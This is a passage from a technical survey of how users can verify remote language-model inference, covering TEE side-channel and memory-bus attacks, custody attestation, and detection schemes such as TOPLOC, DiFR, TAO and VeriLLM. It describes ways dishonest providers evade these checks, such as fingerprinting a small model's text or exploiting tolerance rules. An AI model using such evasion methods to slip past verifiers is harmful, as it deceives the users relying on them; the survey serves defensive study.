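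Guards at the data centre do not protect against TDXRay, because the attacker is whoever runs the host's software, which may be the cloud company itself. Intel's threat model excludes this kind of side channel. In November 2025 the researchers warned Intel and the main companies known to use such hardware to keep prompts private, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Google. They also wrote a replacement tokenizer table for Llama 3.2 whose memory accesses do not depend on the prompt. It is slower than the original, but inference still takes most of the total time. If the tokenizer is part of the measured software, an auditor can check whether a provider has installed such a fix.

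### Whether physical attacks count

The chip makers do not dispute the attacks. Intel (2025) replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. It said it had published these limits in 2021, and declined to list the attacks in the public catalogue of flaws. Intel kept this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD likewise says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

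Intel offers an optional integrity mode on its newer Xeons, which it says gives more protection against attacks that redirect memory accesses, like Battering RAM. It makes no such claim for attacks that only observe memory traffic, like WireTap and TEE.fail. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that no microcode update can change the memory encryption of current processors, so these processors will remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

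Schneier, a security researcher, objects that physical access is the threat that secure enclaves are supposed to resist. This is wrong about Intel's documentation but often right about why people buy the products, since many services use TEEs so that customers need not trust the operator. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) make a narrower objection that is harder to answer. They accept that vendors counter some physical attacks, such as removing memory modules and reading them elsewhere, and do not claim to protect against active tampering. But they object that a quote gives the user no evidence that the machine is in a place where such tampering cannot happen. Most of the paper's authors work at Flashbots, which develops infrastructure for Ethereum and helped to build BuilderNet.

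Large data centres make tampering difficult. The Ritual essay says Google's have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An intruder would have to get equipment past all of these, install it on a running server and retrieve the results, and several people would probably know. The author worries more about less visible attacks, such as an insider tampering with the firmware the cloud supplies, or a government compelling the cloud company to cooperate in secret. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who thinks that removing the host from the trust boundary was always a bad aim. Glaze sees the purpose of confidential computing as making compelled disclosure of customers' data too difficult technically.

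How well data-center guards protect against forged attestations depends on who owns the machine. If the inference firm rents a virtual machine from Google, the guards keep the firm away from the hardware, so it cannot attach an interposer. The developer then doesn't need to trust the firm, as long as Google is honest. If the firm keeps its own servers, the guards work for the firm, and the TEE won't stop it if it is willing to open the case. The developer therefore needs more than the firm's word about who owns the machine.

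### Evidence of who has custody

An ordinary quote does not show who has custody of the machine, so someone else has to vouch for that. Azure and Amazon Web Services (AWS) both do so for their own machines. Azure adds a certificate chain showing that a virtual machine is running in Azure. However, the underlying TDX measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software beneath the customer's system, and outsiders cannot confirm that the running copy matches the published source. AWS Nitro signs a single document that covers both the measurement and the fact that AWS hosts the machine. This is easy to check, but Nitro lacks the hardware memory encryption that Intel and AMD provide, so it offers no protection against an AWS employee with physical access. The Ritual essay argues that all three big clouds require trust in the operator, and that Nitro at least makes this plain.

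Google was the exception when the essay appeared. Its author could run Google's published firmware on a machine at home and get a quote that looked just like one from a Google data centre. Google has since closed much of this gap. Its *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a public registry of Google's TDX machines. Every quote comes with a certificate containing a permanent identifier for the processor, which the user's software looks up in the registry. Google also writes a hash of the customer's project, zone and virtual machine into the quote, so that a quote from one virtual machine cannot pass for another's. Flashbots has added the registry lookup to its own verification software.

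The lookup helps even against a forged quote. If the dishonest host extracts a key from a server in its own building, each quote it forges still has to carry that server's certificate, and the identifier won't be in Google's registry. The forgery would succeed only if the key came from one of Google's own machines, which are guarded.

Flashbots says it would prefer a method that any hosting company could adopt, and names Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). An endorsement is a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. The owner or its representative signs it, rather than Intel, so a small hosting firm could vouch for its servers just as Microsoft does. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), written by three Intel employees, sets out the format. The document, dated 23 July 2026, is still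 a draft, but Intel has released open-source tools to create and check endorsements. The Ritual essay's writers knew of no equivalent for AMD.

An endorsement is only as reliable as its signer, and it can become outdated. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that a corrupt operator could remove an endorsed server from the building, and that the server would keep producing acceptable evidence until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory. The draft has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods and a factory reset when a machine changes owner. The reset gives the machine a new identity and makes the old endorsements useless, but a thief has no reason to perform it.

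POE also doesn't cover the host's software. Data Center Execution Assurance, a design by Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, adds a second security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records what the host machine loaded at start-up. The cloud company certifies the TPM, and the protocol ties its evidence to the TEE's quote so that a cheat cannot combine a quote from one machine with a TPM record from another. When the customer rents a whole physical server, the evidence also covers the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach say that this limits attacks in which a modified hypervisor spies on a TEE. TDXRay is an attack of this kind, so the check might hinder it too, though the prototype was built before TDXRay appeared. The design still depends on the cloud company's honesty. The authors argue that a cloud company that attacked its own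 customers' machines would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain.

"Proof of Cloud" is also the name of an alliance that says it governs and maintains its own database of machines. One member, zkVerify (2025), describes the aim as a shared public registry of hardware identities. People inspect the hardware and attest that a particular provider controls it. The alliance plans two further levels, one using the TPM method and one with continuous monitoring, but neither was in operation when the Ritual essay assessed the project before mid-2026. Outsiders could not search the registry at that point either. Inspecting each processor is also slow. The participants include Phala, Secret, NEAR and Nillion, which all have their own TEE services, so they may vouch for one another's machines.

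By late 2026, a user can check custody of machines in the three largest American clouds, using a different method for each. For a server at a smaller hosting firm, this depends on whether the firm has adopted Intel's scheme or joined the alliance's list.

### Who may join a network

These attacks are most dangerous for networks that let strangers contribute machines. Several blockchain projects had admitted any node that presented a valid quote, regardless of its location or owner. That rule is unsafe if an entrant can forge the quote. WireTap advises such networks to require further permission before trusting a new node.

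The networks largely followed this advice. The Ritual essay reports that those directly attacked either moved to other arrangements or added lists of approved operators, and that BuilderNet already restricted who could take part. No network that published a response said it would stay open to anyone with a valid quote. Chuang and colleagues report a similar shift towards checks on location and, in stricter cases, lists of individual processors known to be in safe places. Secret lets nodes hosted on Azure join without manual approval because Microsoft vouches for them with its signature, while all others need a place on an approved list or a vote.

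Some projects may still be exposed through software they share. Automata provides code that checks Intel quotes on eleven blockchains, and the TEE.fail team got a forged quote past it on a test network. Some projects that use this code add their own restrictions, but any that admit nodes based on the quote alone remain vulnerable to forged quotes.

The damage one false node can do depends on whether the nodes share keys. In Secret, all validators hold the same master key, so a single forgery can expose the whole network. In an inference network where each node has its own keys, a false node can read and falsify only the requests that reach it. This is one reason adding operators tends to improve integrity but weaken secrecy.

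Whether such a network is still open to all depends partly on what "open" means. Anyone with a credit card can rent a machine from Azure or AWS and obtain the company's signature. Marlin Oyster, for example, advertises open admission for operators who use Nitro. But people can no longer join simply by plugging in their own hardware, and most of the network's nodes may end up in buildings owned by two or three companies. POE would give operators more hosting companies to choose from, but an individual could hardly use it to vouch for a server at home, because the signature would come from the person under suspicion.

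Darkbloom, a project of Eigen Labs, tries to let individual owners take part by running inference on their Apple computers. It relies on Apple's attestation and the security features of macOS, and has no hardware memory encryption. The Ritual author, whose firm also works on decentralised AI, compares its strength to that of a hardened Linux container, which is modest protection when the possible attacker owns the machine. The Trustless TEE Initiative wants to build chips that can be trusted no matter who holds them. One of its designs derives the signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy. The research programme for that component alone is due to take four years.

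## How peers compare results when honest machines differ

A peer can recompute an answer without knowing who has custody of the provider's machine, but it needs a rule for deciding whether the two results match. Two GPUs can return different text even when both correctly run the same model on the same prompt.

### Why honest machines disagree

Models store most of their numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds away the rest. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, each number has eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, the format can represent only even whole numbers. Suppose a GPU has to add 256, 1 and 1. Working from the left, it gets 257, which lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. Adding the last 1 gives 256 again. If the GPU adds the two small numbers first,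 it loses nothing:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

Neither order is a mistake. GPUs usually keep extra digits while they add, which makes the discrepancy much smaller but does not remove it.

A single sum inside a model can have thousands of terms. The GPU divides them among many threads and then combines the partial sums, in an order that depends on the chip's design, the software version and the number of GPUs sharing the model. The order can also change with how many other customers' requests the server is handling, so the same machine can give different results for the same input. *DiFR* cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which Qwen3-235B answered one prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and produced 80 different answers.

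Most rounding differences have no visible effect, but one can change the answer when two tokens are almost tied. Suppose our developer asks Llama 3.1 405B about a drug, and on one GPU the scores for the next word are 17.25 for "usually" and 17.125 for "often", which are neighbouring values in bfloat16. On another GPU, rounding swaps the two scores. With sampling switched off, the software picks the token with the highest score, so one answer continues with "usually" and the other with "often". Later tokens depend on that word, so the rest of the two answers can differ in wording and sometimes in substance. With sampling on, a shared seed doesn't prevent this, because the same random draw can select a different token if the probabilities differ slightly.

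In *DiFR*'s tests, the provider and verifier chose the same token more than 98% of the time when given the same seed and preceding text. But if two machines each generated their own answer, with a 2% chance of disagreeing at every token, their answers would diverge after about 50 tokens on average. A verifier therefore does better to process the provider's answer in one pass, as in prefill, than to generate its own, because a disagreement at one token then does not affect the comparison at the next.

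Researchers have proposed at least five definitions of "the same result", from identical bytes to similar statistics.

### Identical bytes

The strictest definition becomes workable if every machine adds in the same order. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, present a software library called RepOps that enforces this. Most of them work at Gensyn, a company that develops decentralised machine learning. The main operation in a language model is matrix multiplication, in which each entry of the result is a sum,

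*C*ij = *A*i1*B*1j + *A*i2*B*2j + … + *A*iK*B*Kj.

RepOps lets the GPU compute different entries in any order, or all at once, because the entries don't affect one another. Within each entry, it always adds the terms in order from 1 to *K*. It also replaces functions such as the exponential with versions that give the same result everywhere. Honest machines then produce the same bits, so they can compare hashes and need no tolerance.

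Verde is a procedure for finding out which provider is wrong when their hashes differ. It treats the model as a sequence of operators, or single steps such as one matrix multiplication. Two or more providers run the same job, and each hashes the inputs and outputs of every operator. If their final results differ, they send these hashes to a referee, who looks for the first operator where the hashes differ. If the providers report the same inputs to that operator but different outputs, the referee recomputes it. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, so the client could act as the referee.

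The referee accepts the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest. If all of them are dishonest, it will accept a wrong result, and if they all return the same wrong result, no dispute begins.

Arun and colleagues measured how much RepOps slows a model down, but they report no rates of missed cheating or false accusation. They argue instead that if honest machines always agree to the last bit, any mismatch exposes a cheat, and any substitution that changes the output causes a mismatch. Such agreement requires every chip to follow the same arithmetic standard, so the published version of RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers, for which compliance is most widespread. It nearly doubled inference time for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on an A100, an older data-centre GPU.

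RepOps also guarantees identical results only when each machine uses a single GPU. At four bytes per weight, our developer's model would need about 1.6 terabytes, twenty times the memory of the largest GPU in the tests. EigenAI, a service from Eigen Labs, also compares bytes but relies on identical GPUs.

### Error bounds for each operation

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) also narrows a dispute to one operator, but it accepts small differences within two kinds of limit on how far an operator's output may deviate. It leaves the GPU's ordinary software in place.

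One limit comes from theory. Let *u* be the largest relative error that rounding can introduce in a single operation. If a machine adds *n* numbers one after another, the computed sum *ŝ* and the exact sum *s* satisfy

|*ŝ* − *s*| ≤ *γ* · (|*x*1| + … + |*x*n|), where *γ* = (*n* − 1)*u* / (1 − (*n* − 1)*u*).

For 32-bit numbers, *u* is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so in the worst case, where every rounding error is in the same direction, a sum of 4,096 terms could be off by 0.024% of the terms' combined size. In practice the errors partly cancel, so Yao and colleagues also use a probabilistic bound that grows with the square root of *n*. For the same sum, this bound is about 0.0015%, at more than 99.9% confidence.

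The other limit comes from measurement. The team ran each model on four types of GPU with 50 inputs, and compared every operator's output between each pair of GPUs. They recorded the size of the differences at a series of percentiles, from the 1st up to the maximum. At each percentile they kept the largest value from any pair or input, and tripled it as a safety margin. For language models, the measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones. The model's owner publishes the measured limits in advance, together with hashes of the weights and of the model's structure.

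When the provider answers a prompt, it records a hash of the model, the input and the output. A challenger can rerun the whole model and open a dispute if the output differs by more than the measured limits. The provider then divides the model into consecutive pieces, the challenger picks the first piece whose results differ by more than its limits, and they repeat this until one operator remains. If the provider's output for that operator falls outside the theoretical bound, the provider loses. Otherwise, a committee reruns the operator and votes using the measured limits.

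To test this, Yao and colleagues simulated a provider that knows all the limits and alters the model's intermediate values to change the next token or the predicted category. Against the measured limits, all 1,250 attempts on each of three models failed. Some attempts succeeded when only the theoretical limits were used. With the probabilistic bound, up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B succeeded, depending on how unlikely the target token was. With the worst-case bound, up to 12.6% succeeded on Qwen3-8B and up to 58.6% on BERT-large, an older and smaller language model.

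The measured limits also led to no false disputes over 1,000 honest inputs, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 in every million answers checked. The attack tests did not include quantised or substituted models. The paper predicts that these will fall far outside even the theoretical bounds, which is plausible for a different model but less obvious for a careful 8-bit copy. All the tests used 32-bit numbers, whereas hosts usually serve language models with 16 bits or fewer, which makes honest rounding differences larger.

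### Fingerprints of internal activations

A verifier can also compare activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. Sending all of them would take too much bandwidth, so *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces them to a fingerprint. One author works at Together AI, which sells inference, and the rest work at Prime Intellect, which trains models on decentralised hardware.

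For every 32 tokens it generates, the provider takes the activations of the model's last layer and keeps the 128 largest, with their positions. Rounding affects large values less than small ones, which sometimes cancel to exactly zero on one machine but not on another. The provider encodes the 128 values as the coefficients of a polynomial to compress them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The verifier runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model in one pass and compares its activations with the fingerprint.

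A floating-point number has an exponent, which gives its scale, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The verifier counts how many of the 128 values differ in exponent from its own. For the rest, it measures how far apart the mantissas are, in units of the last binary digit. With bfloat16, it rejects the answer if more than 38 exponents differ, if the mean mantissa difference exceeds 10, or if the median exceeds 8. VeriLLM, a design from the firm Gradient, also compares internal values against numerical thresholds.

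Ong and colleagues tested three models on A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs, with the model on one GPU or split across two, and with different software for the attention step. The worst honest run had 28 mismatched exponents. When they secretly added instructions to the prompt, even the mildest change, a request to praise tacos, produced at least 67. Using a different model produced at least 125. In these tests, the method therefore flagged no honest runs and missed no changes to the prompt or model. However, they chose the thresholds after looking at some of the same results, so a test on fresh data would be stronger evidence.

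The gap is much narrower for quantisation. The paper reports distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit inference in preliminary experiments, but only by a small margin. It suggests that this may be reliable only when provider and verifier use the same type of hardware and the same attention software. *DiFR* goes further and calls the single global threshold unsuccessful at detecting quantisation.

Fingerprints also cannot show how the provider chose the words. A provider could have a small model write the answer, run the promised model once over the finished text, and submit a valid fingerprint. This would save money because a GPU often processes existing text three to five times faster than it generates new text. By rough arithmetic, a provider that wrote the answer with the 70-billion-weight Llama and then ran the 405-billion-weight one over it would spend about half as much as it would generating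 the answer with the larger model, or less.

TensorCommitments, a scheme by Baser and colleagues, extends the check beyond the last layer. The provider publishes a commitment, a short tag that fixes the activations of every layer before the provider knows which ones the verifier will check. The verifier then selects some layers and requests sampled values from them, along with proofs that the values match the commitment. It recomputes those values from the model's weights, which doesn't require a GPU, and checks that the results agree within a tolerance. Some of the team work at a company, Theseus AI Labs.

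On the 13-billion-weight LLaMA 2, Baser and colleagues report 96.02% detection accuracy for TensorCommitments, against 82.59% for TOPLOC. The two schemes performed about equally on the altered prompts from the TOPLOC paper. TensorCommitments improved detection by 12% when the attacker added noise inside the model and by 48% when the attacker forged the prompt. These results are compatible with TOPLOC's earlier perfect score because the attacks were different. They show how much a detection rate depends on who designs the attacks, and here the designers of TensorCommitments did so. The headline comparison also doesn't include a separate rate of false accusations.

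Checking only samples also limits what TensorCommitments can guarantee. If the verifier selects a faulty layer with probability *p*, a fraction *ρ* of that layer's values are wrong, and the verifier samples *k* of them, it will catch the fault with a probability of at least

*p* · [1 − (1 − *ρ*)^*k*].

With *p* = 0.5, *ρ* = 0.1 and *k* = 20, that is 44%. The scheme favours the layers that most affect the output, but it must also choose some at random. Otherwise, a provider that knew the selection rule would cheat only in layers nobody checks.

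### Replay with shared randomness

The main method in *DiFR* uses the answer itself as evidence, so it needs no fingerprint. The provider and verifier agree on a seed, and the verifier checks whether each token is the one that the model and seed should have produced. The paper's authors include researchers from Harvard, Anthropic and the non-profit FAR AI, and several did the work in MATS, a research training programme.

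Most serving software samples by giving each candidate token *i* a total score

*z*i = *ℓ*i + *T* · *g*i,

where *ℓ*i is the model's score for the token, *T* the temperature and *g*i a random number that depends only on the seed. The software picks the token with the highest total. The verifier makes one pass over the prompt and answer, generates the same random numbers, and computes the gap

*δ* = *z*(verifier's choice) − *z*(provider's token).

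If the verifier and provider chose the same token, *δ* is zero. If the verifier's top token has a total of 9.40 and the provider's token has 9.38, rounding could easily explain the different choice, but it could not if the provider's token had 6.10. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens, capping extreme ones so that a few outliers don't dominate.

To set the threshold, the verifier collects scores from honest runs on every type of machine it is willing to accept. The experiments measured how well the average score separates honest batches of tokens from dishonest ones when at most 1% of the honest batches may fail. Separation was nearly perfect within 300 tokens for models with 4-bit weights. A provider can instead keep full-precision weights and save space by storing the cache, which is the model's working memory of the conversation, in 8 bits. Detecting this typically took 1,000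 to 5,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, because a slightly altered model often matches the original on more than 95% of tokens, and the matching tokens contain no evidence of cheating.

This method catches a provider that has a small model write the text, because the small model would often pick tokens that the seed rules out. But the provider has to accept seeds from customers and disclose how its software samples tokens. At temperature zero, sampling has no random term, so no seed is needed and customers can already check hosts of open-weight models this way. A dishonest host could respond by running the right model only for temperature-zero requests.

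Our developer could check a single 300-token answer for 4-bit weights, but would usually need several answers to detect an 8-bit cache. For such cases, *DiFR* offers a second method that compresses the activations with a random matrix, which both sides generate from a shared seed. It detects 4-bit weights from two tokens and sends 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC. Like TOPLOC, it can't show how the provider chose the words.

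### Comparison of output distributions

Nesa, a company that runs a decentralised inference network, has the loosest standard for what counts as the same result. *Complete Security and Privacy for AI Inference in Decentralized Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, all from Nesa) describes two related checks for everyday requests. In the simpler one, several nodes run the same model, or the same part of a model, on the same input, and the network accepts a result if enough of them agree on it.

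The other check, consensus-based distribution verification, compares statistics instead of individual results. The network combines the nodes' outputs and calculates their mean, standard deviation and possibly other statistics. It compares these with benchmarks, using a hypothesis test or a measure of the distance between distributions. The nodes then decide together whether the match is close enough, using thresholds that adapt to past data and current conditions.

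The part of the paper that describes this method does not specify which statistics the network will use or the thresholds for how far they may vary. It also gives no rates of missed cheating or false accusation. Without these details, an outsider could not reproduce the check or estimate how well it works.

A more basic weakness is that a provider could return wrong values without changing the summary statistics. For example, the lists (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1) have the same mean and standard deviation, although every entry is different. *DiFR* demonstrates a similar problem with a different statistic, the average probability that the true model assigns to the provider's tokens, measured on a logarithmic scale. The researchers adjusted the temperature of a quantised model until this average matched the original's, which made a detector based on it little better than guessing. They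 did not test Nesa's method, but any check on a few known averages is open to this kind of adjustment. If Nesa's thresholds follow past data, a provider might also shift them in its favour by cheating a little more each week.

### The tolerance trade-off

The published results are hard to rank because each team tested different kinds of cheating.

| Method | What the provider records | What the verifier recomputes | Limit for acceptance | Missed cheating | False accusations |
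|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verde with RepOps | Hashes of each operator's inputs and outputs | The whole run; the referee recomputes one operator | Identical bytes | No rate reported | No rate reported |
| TAO | A hash covering model, input and output | The whole model, then ever smaller parts in a dispute | Three times the largest honest difference measured | 0 of 1,250 attacks per model | 0 over 1,000 honest inputs |
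| TOPLOC | The 128 largest last-layer activations for every 32 tokens | One pass over prompt and answer | 38 exponent mismatches; mantissa difference of 10 (mean) and 8 (median) | None in its authors' tests; 82.59% detection accuracy in those of Baser and colleagues | None in its authors' tests |
| TensorCommitments | A commitment to every layer's activations | Sampled values from selected layers | A numerical tolerance | 96.02% detection accuracy | Not given separately |
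| DiFR, token method | The answer and the seed | One pass over prompt and answer | Calibrated on honest runs | Almost none for 4-bit weights after 300 tokens | Up to 1%, by choice |
| Nesa's distribution check | The nodes' outputs | The same input on several nodes | Adaptive; no values given | No rate given with the method | No rate given with the method |

Every method except byte equality faces the same dilemma. Let *τ* be the tolerance, *D*honest the difference between two honest runs and *D*cheat the difference between an honest run and a dishonest one. Then

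false accusations = P(*D*honest > *τ*) and missed cheating = P(*D*cheat ≤ *τ*).

Raising *τ* reduces false accusations but lets more cheating through. This trade-off hardly matters if the provider has swapped in a different model, because almost any reasonable *τ* separates 28 mismatched exponents from 125. Quantisation is harder to detect. An 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 405B is the same model with its numbers rounded more coarsely, so its results differ from the original's in much the same way as those of an honest but unusual machine, though usually by more.

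More evidence helps up to a point. Suppose that the verifier's score for each token varies with standard deviation *σ*, and that cheating raises the average score by *Δ*. If the tokens are independent and the averages roughly follow a bell curve, keeping both error rates at 1% takes about

*n* = (4.65 · *σ*/*Δ*)²

tokens. When *Δ* is a tenth of *σ*, that comes to roughly 2,200 tokens. If the verifier has to accept a wider range of hardware and *σ* doubles as a result, it needs four times as many.

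However, averaging does not remove a constant difference between types of machine. For example, honest providers might average a score of 0 with one GPU and 0.2 with another. If the network accepts both, a provider with the first GPU can cheat in a way that raises its average to 0.1 and still look acceptable, however many tokens the verifier collects.

*DiFR* reports this problem with Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the test had to accept honest runs on both A100 and H200 GPUs, the standard score could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a rare simulated sampling bug. It detected both once provider and verifier used the same hardware and software. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps also helped. The activation method was also less efficient across different GPUs. To detect an 8-bit cache with near-perfect separation, it needed 0.28 bytes per token when both sides used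 H200s, but 7.25 bytes when an H200 checked an A100.

The team left one honest configuration out of the main analysis because its results were so different. It ran the same model with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, another open-source serving engine, and the differences were about as large as those from an 8-bit cache. A tolerance wide enough to accept both programs would also have accepted the cheaper cache, while a tighter one would have led to a false accusation against an honest host.

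A network could set a separate tolerance for each type of hardware and software, but it would then have to know what the provider is using. A dishonest provider has a reason to claim whichever configuration has the widest tolerance. Differences between honest machines also vary with the prompt. Ong and colleagues warn that customers might search for prompts that make honest providers fail, and suggest that verifiers may need to adjust the threshold for each answer.

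*DiFR* recommends the simpler approach of deciding how much deviation the customer will accept. The verifier runs one reference system, makes a small change to it, such as switching to an 8-bit cache, and uses the resulting difference as the limit. Any larger difference fails, whatever its cause. The verifier then doesn't have to test every possible GPU, and the tolerance becomes part of the contract. But a customer who agrees to a limit based on an 8-bit cache can no longer object when a provider uses one, and an honest provider with unusual software could still fail.

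Even small deviations can be harmful. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when several machines share one model, a dishonest participant can do serious damage while staying within the allowed tolerance, and the checks often fail to identify the culprit.

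## How a stake-weighted committee reaches a verdict

A single verifier's report is weak evidence, because the verifier may be lying or may never have run the model. Networks therefore have several verifiers vote. How much a user can trust the verdict depends on how the network picks the voters and how many votes it takes to reject an answer.

### Why votes follow deposits

Anyone can register one computer under many names. If each name had a vote, a provider facing 100 honest verifiers could register 300 false ones and hold 75% of the votes, which is called a Sybil attack. *HadAgent* (Jimenez, Weatherspoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that makes this attack harder by checking everything new nodes do, so that each false identity has to perform real inference. The network still relies on an honest majority among the "master" nodes that approve the results.

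The more common defence is to weight accounts by their deposits instead of counting them equally. New accounts are free, but splitting a deposit of 1,000 tokens across 300 accounts doesn't increase its total weight. A network can apply this weight when it draws the committee or when it counts the votes. If it did both, an account with twice the stake would sit on the committee about twice as often and have twice the votes each time, giving it about four times the influence. Requiring stake makes influence expensive to buy and gives the owner something to lose, but it doesn't show whether the owner is honest or competent.

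### Random selection and sealed votes

Having every verifier check every answer would take too much computation, so the network draws a small committee for each one. The draw has to be unpredictable, or a provider could cheat only when verifiers colluding with it were on the committee. Many designs make the draw with a verifiable random function (VRF), which takes an input and a secret key and returns a number that looks random. It also returns a proof that the number is the only one that key could produce from that input. Anyone with the matching public key can check the proof.

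In one kind of lottery, each participant runs the VRF on a public random value and wins a seat if the result, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is below

*p*i = *c* · *w*i / (*w*1 + *w*2 + … + *w*N),

where *w*i is the participant's weight and *c* the average committee size. With *c* = 21, someone with 2% of the total weight has a 42% chance of a seat. *Proof of Commitment* (2026) describes such a lottery, although its weights are not based on stake. *TRUST* (2026), a design for auditing AI services, uses a VRF to pick auditors according to their stake.

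If verifiers voted in the open, the later ones could copy the earlier ones without doing any work. In *TRUST*, each auditor first publishes only the hash

*C* = *H*(vote ‖ salt),

where the salt is a random string. Without the salt, anyone could hash "pass" and "fail" and see which one matched. Once the deadline for these commitments has passed, the auditors reveal their votes and salts, and a program on the blockchain checks them against the hashes. An auditor who commits but doesn't reveal forfeits the stake for that round, which discourages people from withholding a vote when they see that they are losing. Sealed votes stop strangers from copying one another, but colluding verifiers can still agree on a verdict by private message.

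### VeriLLM from prompt to verdict

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) combines these parts into a full procedure for language models. Several of the researchers work at Gradient. Their network splits a model into consecutive blocks of layers, and a group of nodes holds identical copies of each block. This would suit our developer's Llama 3.1 405B, which is too large for one GPU.

A central scheduler receives the prompt. For each group, it runs a verifiable random function (VRF) on the hash of the request, the group's position and size, and uses the result to shuffle the list of nodes. The node at the top becomes the provider for that block, and the next few become its verifiers. All nodes must lock up a deposit, but the shuffle gives each an equal chance of being selected, so a node's influence is proportional to its deposit only if all deposits are equal.

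The scheduler cannot invent a committee, because the proof would fail. But it holds the VRF key, so it knows the committee before anyone else does. A corrupt scheduler could tell a dishonest provider which jobs colluding verifiers will check. In the researchers' tests, removing the random selection made collusion succeed 6.4 times as often.

As the model generates the answer, each provider commits to its activations, which the paper calls hidden states. The provider arranges them in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes in which the top hash, the root, fixes every value below it. It signs a root for every token, so it can't change the values later. It can also show that a value belongs to the tree by supplying a short chain of hashes instead of the whole tree.

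Once the answer is complete, the scheduler sends each verifier the recorded inputs to its block for all the tokens. The verifier processes them in one prefill pass and publishes a Merkle root of its own activations for the last token before the scheduler sends it the provider's activations. It then checks whether the two sets match within a tolerance and posts a sealed verdict.

Next, the scheduler uses the VRF to choose some positions among the last token's activations. The draw depends on the roots the verifiers have already posted, so they could not have prepared only those values. The verifiers open their verdicts and reveal the sampled values, and the blockchain program checks these against the roots and the provider's numbers. A verifier that skipped the work would have to guess the sampled values. The verifiers of the last block also check that the activations lead to the tokens in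 the answer, which is meant to catch a provider that used a small model to write the text.

The version analysed in the paper's appendix counts votes by linking any two verifiers whose results differ by at most 2*ρ*, where *ρ* is the most an honest result should deviate from the true one. If a linked group contains more than half the committee, it becomes the reference. The network accepts the provider's result if it is within 2*ρ* of any result in that group.

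As written, this rule lets a dishonest minority widen the tolerance. Suppose four honest verifiers report 0, three dishonest ones report 2*ρ*, 4*ρ* and 6*ρ*, and the provider's result is 8*ρ*. Each report is close enough to the next to form one group of seven, and the provider's result is close enough to the last of them to pass. The paper's proof excludes this case by assuming that dishonest verifiers guess blindly and almost never land within 3*ρ* of the truth. But a dishonest verifier could run the model and then shift the numbers, and the wider tolerance might be enough for a quantised copy to pass.

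A rejected provider can appeal once, to a larger committee. In the paper's example, an accepted provider earns 6 units and a rejected one loses 2. One that appeals ends up with 6 if it wins and loses 10 if it fails. If *q* is its chance of winning, appealing is worthwhile when

6*q* − 10(1 − *q*) > −2, which means *q* > 1/2.

An honest provider should therefore appeal and a dishonest one should not, provided that the larger committee is usually right. Wang and colleagues show that the error rate stays below *ξ* if the committee has more than

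ln(1/*ξ*) / (2(*h* − 1/2)²)

members, where *h* is the chance that a member is honest and reports an accurate result. For *h* = 0.7 and an error rate of 1%, that takes 58 verifiers.

### Whether checking costs 1% of inference

Wang and colleagues put the cost of verification at about 1% of the cost of inference, because the verifier needs only a prefill pass. Their account of the two phases implies a simple formula. Let the prompt have *P* tokens and the answer *T*, and let a GPU take *k* times as long to generate a token as to process an existing one. Ignoring the extra work that attention needs on long texts,

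checking time / inference time = (*P* + *T*) / (*P* + *kT*).

| Prompt and answer, in tokens | *k* = 4 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 1,000 | 27% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 512 and 128 | 63% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 and 100 | 97% | 51% | 17% |

For the ratio to be 1% or less, *k* must be at least 100 + 99*P*/*T*. Even with a negligible prompt, generation has to be at least a hundred times slower per token than prefill. One of the paper's test runs had a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, which would require a *k* of at least 496. A GPU that serves one customer at a time may come near the 1% figure on short prompts with long answers. On a busy server that generates text for many customers together, *k* is often only three to five, and the claim fails at every length. It also fails when a developer pastes in a long document and asks for a short summary.

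The formula gives the overhead of one verifier, so seven verifiers at 1% each add 7%. Having the groups check their blocks simultaneously shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. A prefill pass saves time because the GPU handles the tokens together instead of reading the weights from memory again for each one. It doesn't save much arithmetic, since the model still processes every token.

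### Detection and conviction

VeriLLM claims to be secure if at least one verifier per job is honest. One honest verifier may be enough to detect a wrong answer. If attackers hold 30% of the stake and the network draws seven seats independently in proportion to stake, the chance that attackers hold all seven is 0.3⁷, or about 0.02%, so almost every committee includes someone else who can see that the answer is wrong.

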